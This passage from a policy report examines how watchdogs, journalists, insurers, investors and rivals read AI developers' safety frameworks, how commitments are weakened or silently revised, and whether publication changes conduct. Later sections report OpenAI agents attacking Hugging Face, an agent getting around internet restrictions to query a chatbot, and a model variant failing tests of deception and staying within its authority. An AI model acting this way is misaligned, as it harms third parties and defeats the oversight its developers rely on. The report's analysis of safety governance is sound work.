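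The average fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and new companies, including xAI, which scored only 14. But Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, and some companies stopped publishing information they used to release. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies try to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

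The Future of Life Institute has also got more information from developers. In December 2025, the institute announced that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The index now counts answering the survey as one of its 37 indicators, so a company can improve its record by responding.

The evidence that scores improve the frameworks themselves is much weaker. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and the changes lost them points on several criteria. Google DeepMind's earlier version set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version compares progress with unspecified "historical rates". xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its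 safeguards.

Meta is the most likely example of a developer improving its framework in response to a poor grade. It rose from sixth to fourth place in the July 2026 safety index, and the Future of Life Institute praised its framework for giving more detail on how the company identifies risks. But the institute also notes that developers were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so Meta may have been responding to those deadlines instead.

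### Journalists rely on watchdogs

Journalists usually cover safety frameworks after someone else has read them. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, reported the Future of Life Institute's grades three days after the institute released its winter index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) drew on the next edition to report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. The press also got the accusations that OpenAI broke SB 53 from a watchdog, the Midas Project.

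These stories suggest that coverage depends on when watchdogs publish. The Future of Life Institute releases its index twice a year, so a developer that weakens a promise just after one edition may get no coverage for months unless another watchdog notices. We can't tell from these stories how many journalists read frameworks and find nothing to report.

It is also unclear whether the coverage affects developers' decisions. Unlike local reporting on fracking, a story about a weaker pause commitment gives most readers nothing they can act on.

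### What insurers ask for

An insurer that might have to pay for an AI accident has a financial reason to find out how well a company manages the risk. So far, though, many insurers have tried to avoid the risk instead. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the think tank CSIS, cites a report that US state regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI, including one for general liability insurance that took effect in January 2026.

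Insurers don't always use the exclusions they get approved. AIG, for instance, got permission for one but said it had no current plans to apply it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a Verisk vice president who reported great interest in the new wording but didn't know how many insurers were adopting it. The law firm Fenwick says some insurers are instead changing their policies to make clear which AI risks they cover.

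Insurers that do offer cover ask for information in several ways.

- Beazley's underwriters ask a set of questions about how a customer governs its use of AI, and make the answers a condition of cover.
- Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance. Under its policies of this type, it pays if a system performs worse than an agreed standard.
- Several large insurers, including AIG and Hiscox, added AI sections to their 2026 renewal forms, according to Security Frontier's *What Your Cyber Insurer Now Asks About AI*. This is an online guide based on secondary material, so it is weaker evidence than the other two examples.

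Most of these questions are for businesses that use AI, not for the companies that develop the most capable models. There is no good evidence that any insurer uses a published safety framework to decide whom to cover or what to charge.

This may be because frameworks don't contain what an insurer needs to set a premium. The insurer has to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be, but none of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored states an acceptable probability of harm. An insurer can also ask a developer for confidential information. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that public test results and restricted access to new models left insurers unable to evaluate the most advanced systems.

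Even an insurer that covered a developer would have a limited interest in preventing a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Its insurers would pay at most that amount whether OpenAI were liable for $1 billion, the level above which SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic, or for $10 billion. They therefore have a reason to care how likely a large accident is, but much less reason to care how far its cost exceeds their limit.

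#### The lesson from cyber insurance

Some people hope that AI insurance will develop as cyber insurance did. The essay *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* points out that businesses applying for cyber insurance must answer long questionnaires about their security. It argues that AI insurers could similarly require good risk management instead of refusing cover.

Cyber insurance is not a very encouraging precedent for AI insurance. It took about twenty years to mature, and a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which CSIS describes, concludes that it largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and coverage, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and reimbursed companies that paid ransoms, which may have helped fund further attacks. CSIS argues that cyber insurers never had a good way to check what customers told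 them. AI insurers that accepted developers' frameworks without checking them would have the same problem.

### Investors and business customers

Most of the evidence on investors is about what companies tell them, not what they read. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of US annual reports, which found that companies discussing AI risks wrote mainly about legal and competitive concerns. They also quote the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which called AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent". The committee's complaint suggests some investors want better information about AI, though not necessarily about catastrophic risk.

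Saeri and colleagues emailed companies to invite them to correct errors in the study or add missing documents. The emails reached 173 of the 200 companies, but only 16 replied. A request from a large shareholder might have received more attention.

Investors in a private developer can ask for internal documents before investing, so they may not need its public framework. If the developer later sells shares to the public, far more people will have a reason to study its risks. But they will probably look first at the risk factors in its prospectus, where a false statement could give them grounds to sue.

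Business customers have a more direct reason to care, because their contracts leave them with much of the risk. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid it in the previous twelve months. A company that paid $200,000 and then lost $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000 under that limit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google protect customers against some intellectual property claims, but not claims over injuries or AI-driven cyberattacks.

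CSIS reports that even large customers often accept these terms because only a handful of companies sell the most capable models. A customer that reads a weak framework may therefore be unable to demand a better one, or to get better terms by switching to another developer.

Some evidence suggests that business customers encourage transparency in general. The three highest scorers in Wan and colleagues' index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. But IBM's missing safety framework suggests that these customers may care more about subjects such as training data than about catastrophic risk. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that businesses use the Future of Life Institute's grades to compare suppliers' governance, though this doesn't show that they do.

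### Rivals and the clauses that depend on them

Some developers define their duties partly by what their competitors do. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, which has since been replaced, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Google DeepMind added one in the third version of its framework, after Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted theirs. Meta makes comparison with competitors part of its threshold, which a model crosses only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat.

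The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can use another company's model. Suppose that either of two models, released without safeguards, would help 100 would-be attackers, and both together would help 105. If developer A has already released its model without safeguards, developer B raises the total by only 5 by doing the same. The clause in B's framework might then allow B to drop its safeguards.

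But once B has done so, A can make the same argument. Restoring A's safeguards would only reduce the number of attackers who get help from 105 to 100, because the others could use B's model. Each company can truthfully say that its own safeguards would make little difference, although both companies together could reduce the number to zero.

Stelling and colleagues report a concern that framework clauses allowing developers to lower their safeguards could lower standards across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, replies that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if competitors were less careful. Both points are reasonable, so a common legal minimum may work better than separate promises. SB 53 doesn't set one, and a developer that uses such a clause is still following its framework.

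Publishing frameworks makes it easier for developers to learn from one another, but the low median score suggests they don't often copy the best ideas. Some similarities between frameworks may also come from the shared commitments companies made in Seoul. Google DeepMind may have borrowed its competitor clause from Anthropic or OpenAI, though it could have reached the same idea independently because it faced the same commercial pressure.

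#### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

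Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers, because new companies would have to pay for more staff, technology and internal reviews, which would slow them down. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned Governor Newsom in 2025 that large companies could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

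The objection would be strongest if California extended the new duties to small developers. Most start-ups fall below SB 53's revenue threshold, so the present definition would exempt them. Larger rivals that had spent less on monitoring would have to catch up with OpenAI. That would help OpenAI commercially, but it would also give developers less reason to relax their safeguards when a competitor does.

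OpenAI's request shows that a developer that has paid for a safeguard may want the law to bind its competitors. It isn't evidence that OpenAI was responding to a rival's framework, because the request came after a public attack and expensive changes to the company's own safeguards.

| Reader | Power over developers | Evidence that they read frameworks | Evidence that their reading changes developers' decisions |
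|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and raters | Reputation; advice to officials; sometimes access to internal systems | Strong: detailed scores and comparisons | Moderate for disclosure, weak for safety |
| Journalists | Publicity | Moderate, but mostly through watchdogs and ratings | Weak |
| Insurers | Can refuse cover, raise premiums or set conditions | None of good quality for published frameworks | None of good quality |
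| Investors | Can withhold money or, in some companies, vote | Weak: mostly about what companies disclose | Weak |
| Business customers | Can buy elsewhere, but have few suppliers to choose from | Weak | Weak |
| Rivals | Can compete, copy practices or lobby for common rules | Moderate: several frameworks refer to competitors' conduct | Weak, and the effect could be weaker safeguards |

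## Are safety frameworks becoming boilerplate, and is there too much to read?

Annual reports and privacy notices became longer and vaguer, and safety frameworks show some signs of doing the same. Parts of them could apply to any developer, and most revisions have weakened more existing commitments than they strengthened. Length is a smaller problem for specialists, who could probably read a year's worth of the largest developers' publications in about a month of full-time work.

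### Four tests for boilerplate

Four questions help to find boilerplate in a framework.

- Could another developer publish the same passage after changing only the company's name?
- Does the passage lack a number, or any other condition that an outsider could check?
- Do phrases such as "may", "consider" and "as appropriate" leave the developer free to do nothing?
- Does the passage fail to name a result that would oblige the developer to act?

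One "yes" is only a warning sign, but a passage that gets four is almost useless to a reader. METR found that developers generally cover the same subjects, such as testing, security and accountability. This shared structure makes frameworks easier to compare and doesn't count against them. Shared sentences are more worrying, and they may become more common because METR (2025) has posted framework text written in a developer's voice, which a company could adapt instead of working out its own.

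### The same threshold in two frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) both set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that such a model could help build more dangerous successors faster than anyone can test or secure them.

A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold if the company has used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic's models cross its threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

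Anthropic also explains what doubling the rate of progress means. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the rate, a developer would make two years' progress in one, so the combined effect would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

| Test | Google DeepMind, April 2026 version | Anthropic, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
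| Would it fit another developer? | Yes, without any change | Not easily, because it depends on Anthropic's own staff and definitions |
| Is there a number to check? | No | Yes: a doubling, or replacing staff at up to five times the cost |
| How much discretion is left? | A lot, since "substantially" and "historical rates" have no definition | Some, since Anthropic decides what it expects and what caused it |
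| What must follow? | A written safety case and an internal review before release or high-risk internal use | An outside review, if the company's risk report has significant redactions; a delay only in certain competitive situations |

Google DeepMind's threshold is close to boilerplate, but when a model crosses it, the company must write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, although it can decide that a different level is adequate.

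Anthropic's passage is more precise about the threshold than about what happens next. Anthropic promises to delay a model if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that the model is safe, or if its competitors have strong safeguards that it can't yet match. In other situations, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

The number is also harder to use than it looks. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, but the tools kept it at its usual speed. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise have been, but under the July version Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed. The policy is at least explicit about this, so critics can object.

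Google DeepMind's section on governance is a better example of pure boilerplate. In one short paragraph, the company claims that responsibilities "are clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" without naming a single person, committee or role. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section "thin" but describes the new version as an improvement overall. Anthropic names a Responsible Scaling Officer, lists the officer's duties and promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Internal governance is one of the ten topics in SB 53, so Google DeepMind may have covered it mainly to comply, much as some companies responded to the GDPR by mentioning more topics and saying less about each.

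Vague wording is common elsewhere too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" even for major decisions like pausing development, and often leave it unclear who can make or veto them. Stelling and colleagues accept that some flexibility may be sensible while the science is uncertain, and Google DeepMind gives the same reason for relying partly on subjective judgement. But a company can name the committee that decides even if it is uncertain how to measure a risk.

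### How a threshold lost its number

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework dropped the example of a doubling ("2x") and the 2020–2024 baseline from its research threshold.

Suppose AI systems gained 10 points a year on some measure of ability from 2020 to 2024, then 15 points in 2025 and 20 in 2026. The 2026 figure is double the old baseline, so if Google DeepMind's models had caused the increase, a critic could argue that they had crossed the threshold. Under the new wording, the company could treat 2025 as part of the historical record and describe 2026 as an increase of only a third. The baseline can therefore rise as progress speeds up.

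In the announcement of that version, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions of critical capability levels, its name for these thresholds. Someone who read only the announcement would know that the definitions had changed, but not that one had become less precise.

Other developers have removed numbers as well. Until June 2026, xAI would release a model only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. The company replaced this condition with general "risk acceptance criteria". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a rule that required a full assessment once a model became notably more capable in risky areas, which it had defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power. It replaced the rule with a duty to publish risk reports every three to six months.

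### How often do developers announce such changes?

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers tell readers about changes like these. Twelve developers have published frameworks, and Zhu collected 43 versions of them, along with nine related documents and every changelog or announcement the developers had issued. Seven of these developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

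A commitment is any statement that the developer will, or may, follow a practice. Zhu counted a change to a commitment as material if it altered the scope, the threshold, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what happens as a result. Adding a commitment also counted as a material change. Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the developer's own account of the revision.

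- The change is announced if the account makes clear that this commitment, or a specific group containing it, changed in this direction.
- It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment or its group but not the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft, for example, reported "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework when it had cut reviews from every six months to every twelve.
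- It is silent if the account doesn't identify the change at all.

Zhu calculated two rates from these categories:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision contained 32 material changes. The company announced 8, partly announced 11, including the removal of the "2x", and did not announce 13. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is therefore 75 percent (24 of 32). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 41 percent (13 of 32).

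| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
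| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of its changes, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent. But the table omits five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a copy that marks every edit. Zhu treated the rate for those as zero.

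OpenAI's revision shows how readers can miss a change even when a developer publishes a detailed list. OpenAI's changelog had twelve items, including the clause about competitors with weaker safeguards. But OpenAI did not list its removal of a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access", which left only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. It also did not list a new footnote under which smaller or modified versions of a model below the "High" threshold would ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

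Readers didn't necessarily learn more from a longer explanation. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite ran to more than 14,000 words, yet two-thirds of the material changes were unannounced or only partly announced. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more changes, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

Developers sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file but kept the same label. Most of the changes were trivial, but Meta's replacement in March 2025 narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

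#### Are the commitments getting weaker?

Of the 306 changes Zhu traced to existing commitments, 230, or 75 percent, weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. That share excludes 173 new commitments, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of all changes made the frameworks weaker. If all the new commitments count as improvements, the share falls to 48 percent. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it weakened a commitment in one way and strengthened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75 percent figure would be 70 percent.

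Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. By the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, against 52 percent of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were almost the same, at 33 and 30 percent. Developers therefore seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but to be less clear about the direction when they weaken something. Zhu doesn't claim to know the motive. It could be deliberate, or people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

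#### Did SB 53 make revisions clearer?

The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67 percent for the five afterwards. This increase is not evidence that the law made developers less open, because the groups are small and mostly involve different developers. Of the two developers in both groups, Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48.

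The result suggests that the duty to justify a material modification hasn't solved the problem. A developer can give an honest reason for rewriting its framework without listing what it changed, so Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change.

#### How reliable are the figures?

One of Anthropic's Claude language models made the first pass through the 710 commitments. Zhu then checked 244 of the decisions individually and accepted most of the rest after checking a sample. Later, Zhu ran the model three more times and re-examined all 249 commitments for which any run differed from the earlier decisions.

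Zhu measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu's decisions about whether a change was material, at 0.94 and 1.00. Agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

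The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Both rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. If each section counts as a single unit, the strict rate is 49 percent and the lenient rate 20 percent.

The most serious weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules. Agreement among the models doesn't rule out shared mistakes, and all the models came from a company whose framework is in the study. Zhu has published the documents and every coding decision, so other researchers can check them. Until someone does, the individual examples are stronger evidence than the percentages.

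### How long would it take to read everything?

The frameworks themselves are fairly short. System cards can be much longer.

| Document | Pages |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework, April 2026 | 20 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | 21 |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, July 2026 | At least 17 |
| Meta's framework, April 2026 | At least 44 |
| Microsoft's framework, February 2026 | At least 16 |
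| Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 43 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 120 |

The five frameworks average about 24 pages, and possibly more, because three of the page counts are minimums based on the page numbers Zhu cites. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. OpenAI made at least four major releases between February and September 2026, a rate of six a year, though other developers may release fewer.

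These figures give a rough range for one person's annual reading. The estimate assumes 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, the speed McDonald and Cranor used for privacy notices. It also assumes that the person reads each framework twice, at the start of the year and after a revision.

| | Light year | Heavy year |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 8 |
| Frameworks per developer, at 24 pages each | 1 | 2 |
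| System cards per developer | 3 | 6 |
| Pages per system card | 43 | 120 |
| Total pages | 885 | 6,528 |
| Reading time | 24 hours | 174 hours |

Reading these documents would take between three days and just over four weeks of full-time work. System cards account for 73 percent of the pages in the lighter year and 88 percent in the heavier one, so shortening the frameworks would save little time. The estimate leaves out other documents, such as the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

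Reading each document once isn't enough to find out what has changed. Tracing the 710 commitments in Zhu's study, at five minutes each, would take another 59 hours. The amount to read is also growing unevenly across companies. Of the 17 English-language frameworks and related documents in Zhu's collection from the first seven months of 2026, 11 are Anthropic's.

A research group or regulator can easily spare 174 hours a year. The 244 hours that McDonald and Cranor estimated for privacy notices were a much heavier burden because every customer would have had to spend them. A journalist or legislative assistant who covers AI among many other subjects has much less time and will probably continue to rely on specialists.

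### Do parallel documents add information?

There is so much to read partly because developers write separate documents for different purposes. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of how it manages the risks it considers most serious. Anthropic explains in the policy that it prefers to address additional legal requirements elsewhere to keep the policy focused.

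The compliance framework does contain extra information, such as risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't list among its main thresholds. The two documents also define catastrophe differently. SB 53's definition includes incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, whereas the policy covers threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A company could reasonably want separate rules for such different levels of harm.

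But the split makes promises harder to track. Anthropic's policy used to include plans for independent security testing and an audit of a sample of its security controls. The February 2026 rewrite removed these plans, and Zhu found the nearest equivalent in the compliance framework, which says more generally that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic's account of the rewrite didn't mention the move. Someone who read only the new policy might think the company had abandoned the promise. They would have to compare the old policy with the compliance framework to see that the promise had moved and become less specific.

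The compliance framework's changelog covers four versions, but Anthropic had removed the first three from its website by the time Zhu looked for them. Outsiders can read what the company says it changed but can't compare the texts. Anthropic does keep earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy online.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the same four measures for frontier developers appear repeatedly in American and international rules, so a developer could probably meet much of what those rules require with one core document and a short supplement for each law. Additional full-length frameworks will help readers only if each contains different commitments and explains how they relate to those in the others.

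### Could language models do the reading?

A language model can read thousands of pages quickly and cheaply, so the volume of text is a weaker objection to disclosure than it was for annual reports or privacy notices. A watchdog could have a model compare every new framework with the previous version on the day it came out. Zhu's results suggest that current models can find changed commitments fairly consistently, but still need supervision when they judge what a company has told its readers.

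Developers may also adapt to software that reads their frameworks. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang, 2023) studied this in company filings, using automated downloads of a company's past filings to estimate how much of its audience was software. Companies that expected more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and used fewer of the negative words that investors' software looked for.

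The timing supports the idea that companies were responding to the software. In 2011, two finance researchers published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents, and investors began using it to score filings automatically. Companies whose filings were often read by software then used fewer words from that list, relative to words that only an older, general-purpose list classed as negative. This made their filings score as more positive, but the companies didn't necessarily have less bad news.

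A safety framework would be just as easy to adjust. If a model mechanically applied Stelling and colleagues' preference for "we will" over "we may consider", a developer could replace "we may consider additional safeguards" with "we will apply safeguards as appropriate". The new sentence sounds firmer but still lets the developer decide that no safeguards are appropriate. A capable model might detect this, but a developer can test drafts on the same models that its critics use, and some developers make those models.

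Software is most useful for frameworks that contain specific commitments, because it can quickly find the ones that changed. It can't recover information that the developer left out. For example, using a model to compare every version of Google DeepMind's framework can show that "2x" disappeared in September 2025, but not how much acceleration the company would now consider substantial.

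## Has publication changed what AI developers do so far?

Developers have changed their conduct to fit their published frameworks, rewritten the frameworks to fit their conduct, and changed their conduct for other reasons, such as an accident. Anthropic and OpenAI both credit their frameworks with changing particular safety decisions, but there is no good evidence yet that SB 53 has changed any.

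### Restrictions that followed a published threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to applying safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical level, regardless of its plans for release. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

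On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had confirmed the rating, the first time it had rated a model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which Astra combined previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

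OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's account links one change closely to the threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's general rule, which was to monitor training and tests that gave its most capable models access to tools. After OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The Hugging Face breach in July could explain the general rule, but it doesn't easily explain why OpenAI went further for Astra then.

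Still, OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough to release a Critical model, and it released Astra that September. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, so it would probably have restricted a better hacking model even without a framework. The framework may have mattered mainly because it specified in advance which finding would require action.

The evidence about motives is better for Anthropic. The company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy required a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025, including classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

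Karnofsky (2026), who led the later rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) without something like the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that the work depended on many teams with other priorities, and that a publicly declared company goal made the work harder for them to neglect.

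He also gives an example of publication itself having an effect. Anthropic published a report on how it met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later considered loosening a safeguard, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The report was also for Anthropic's board, so the board may have influenced staff as much as the public audience did.

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies, so he has an incentive to think they work. But he also worries that the security standard drew effort towards protecting model weights and away from less glamorous measures that would guard against more kinds of attack.

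### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had already changed its policy several times after struggling to follow it. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky wrote that stopping employees with authorised access from stealing the model weights would have been unrealistic in the time available.

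Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, was a much larger change. It dropped Anthropic's pledge not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

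Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite.

- Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
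- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and US federal politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had called its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

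Karnofsky also argues that the old pledge made honest risk assessment harder, because Anthropic would have had to slow down or pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. A published commitment can therefore give a developer a reason to deny that a risk has arrived, even if it can also lead the developer to take that risk more seriously.

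Some critics think Anthropic gave up its promises when they became inconvenient. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay in the newsletter thezvi, argues that the company now relies on arguments it finds reasonable instead of firm barriers to release. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay on the online forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but points out that the company always had the right to revise the policy.

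The timing gives the critics some support. The old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. However, Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite since February 2025, and Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks even though the threshold did not require it. Anthropic therefore probably didn't rewrite the policy at the last minute to avoid the rule. But Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic wanted to change its commitments for higher thresholds before they took effect, since its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds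 within two years.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first, but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

Publication made it easy for critics to see that Anthropic had dropped the pledge, but it did not stop the company from doing so. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had written that the law would ensure developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly". The company announced the end of the pledge openly and explained it at length. The pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, not in the separate framework it uses to comply with SB 53.

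### Pauses after incidents and internal tests

OpenAI slowed or paused some of its work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. Some of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

| OpenAI's decision | Reason it gave | Did a published threshold call for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face breach and signs that Astra might be Critical | Partly |
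| Delay to its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August | The need for safer training environments and more evidence that its models were aligned | Partly |
| Pause in training its most capable models, September | An agent got around internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot | Not clearly |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Worse results than GPT-6 Astra in tests of deception and of staying within its authority | No |

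The breach prompted some of these changes before the Critical threshold became relevant. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" its Preparedness Framework. The new monitoring was expensive, adding roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

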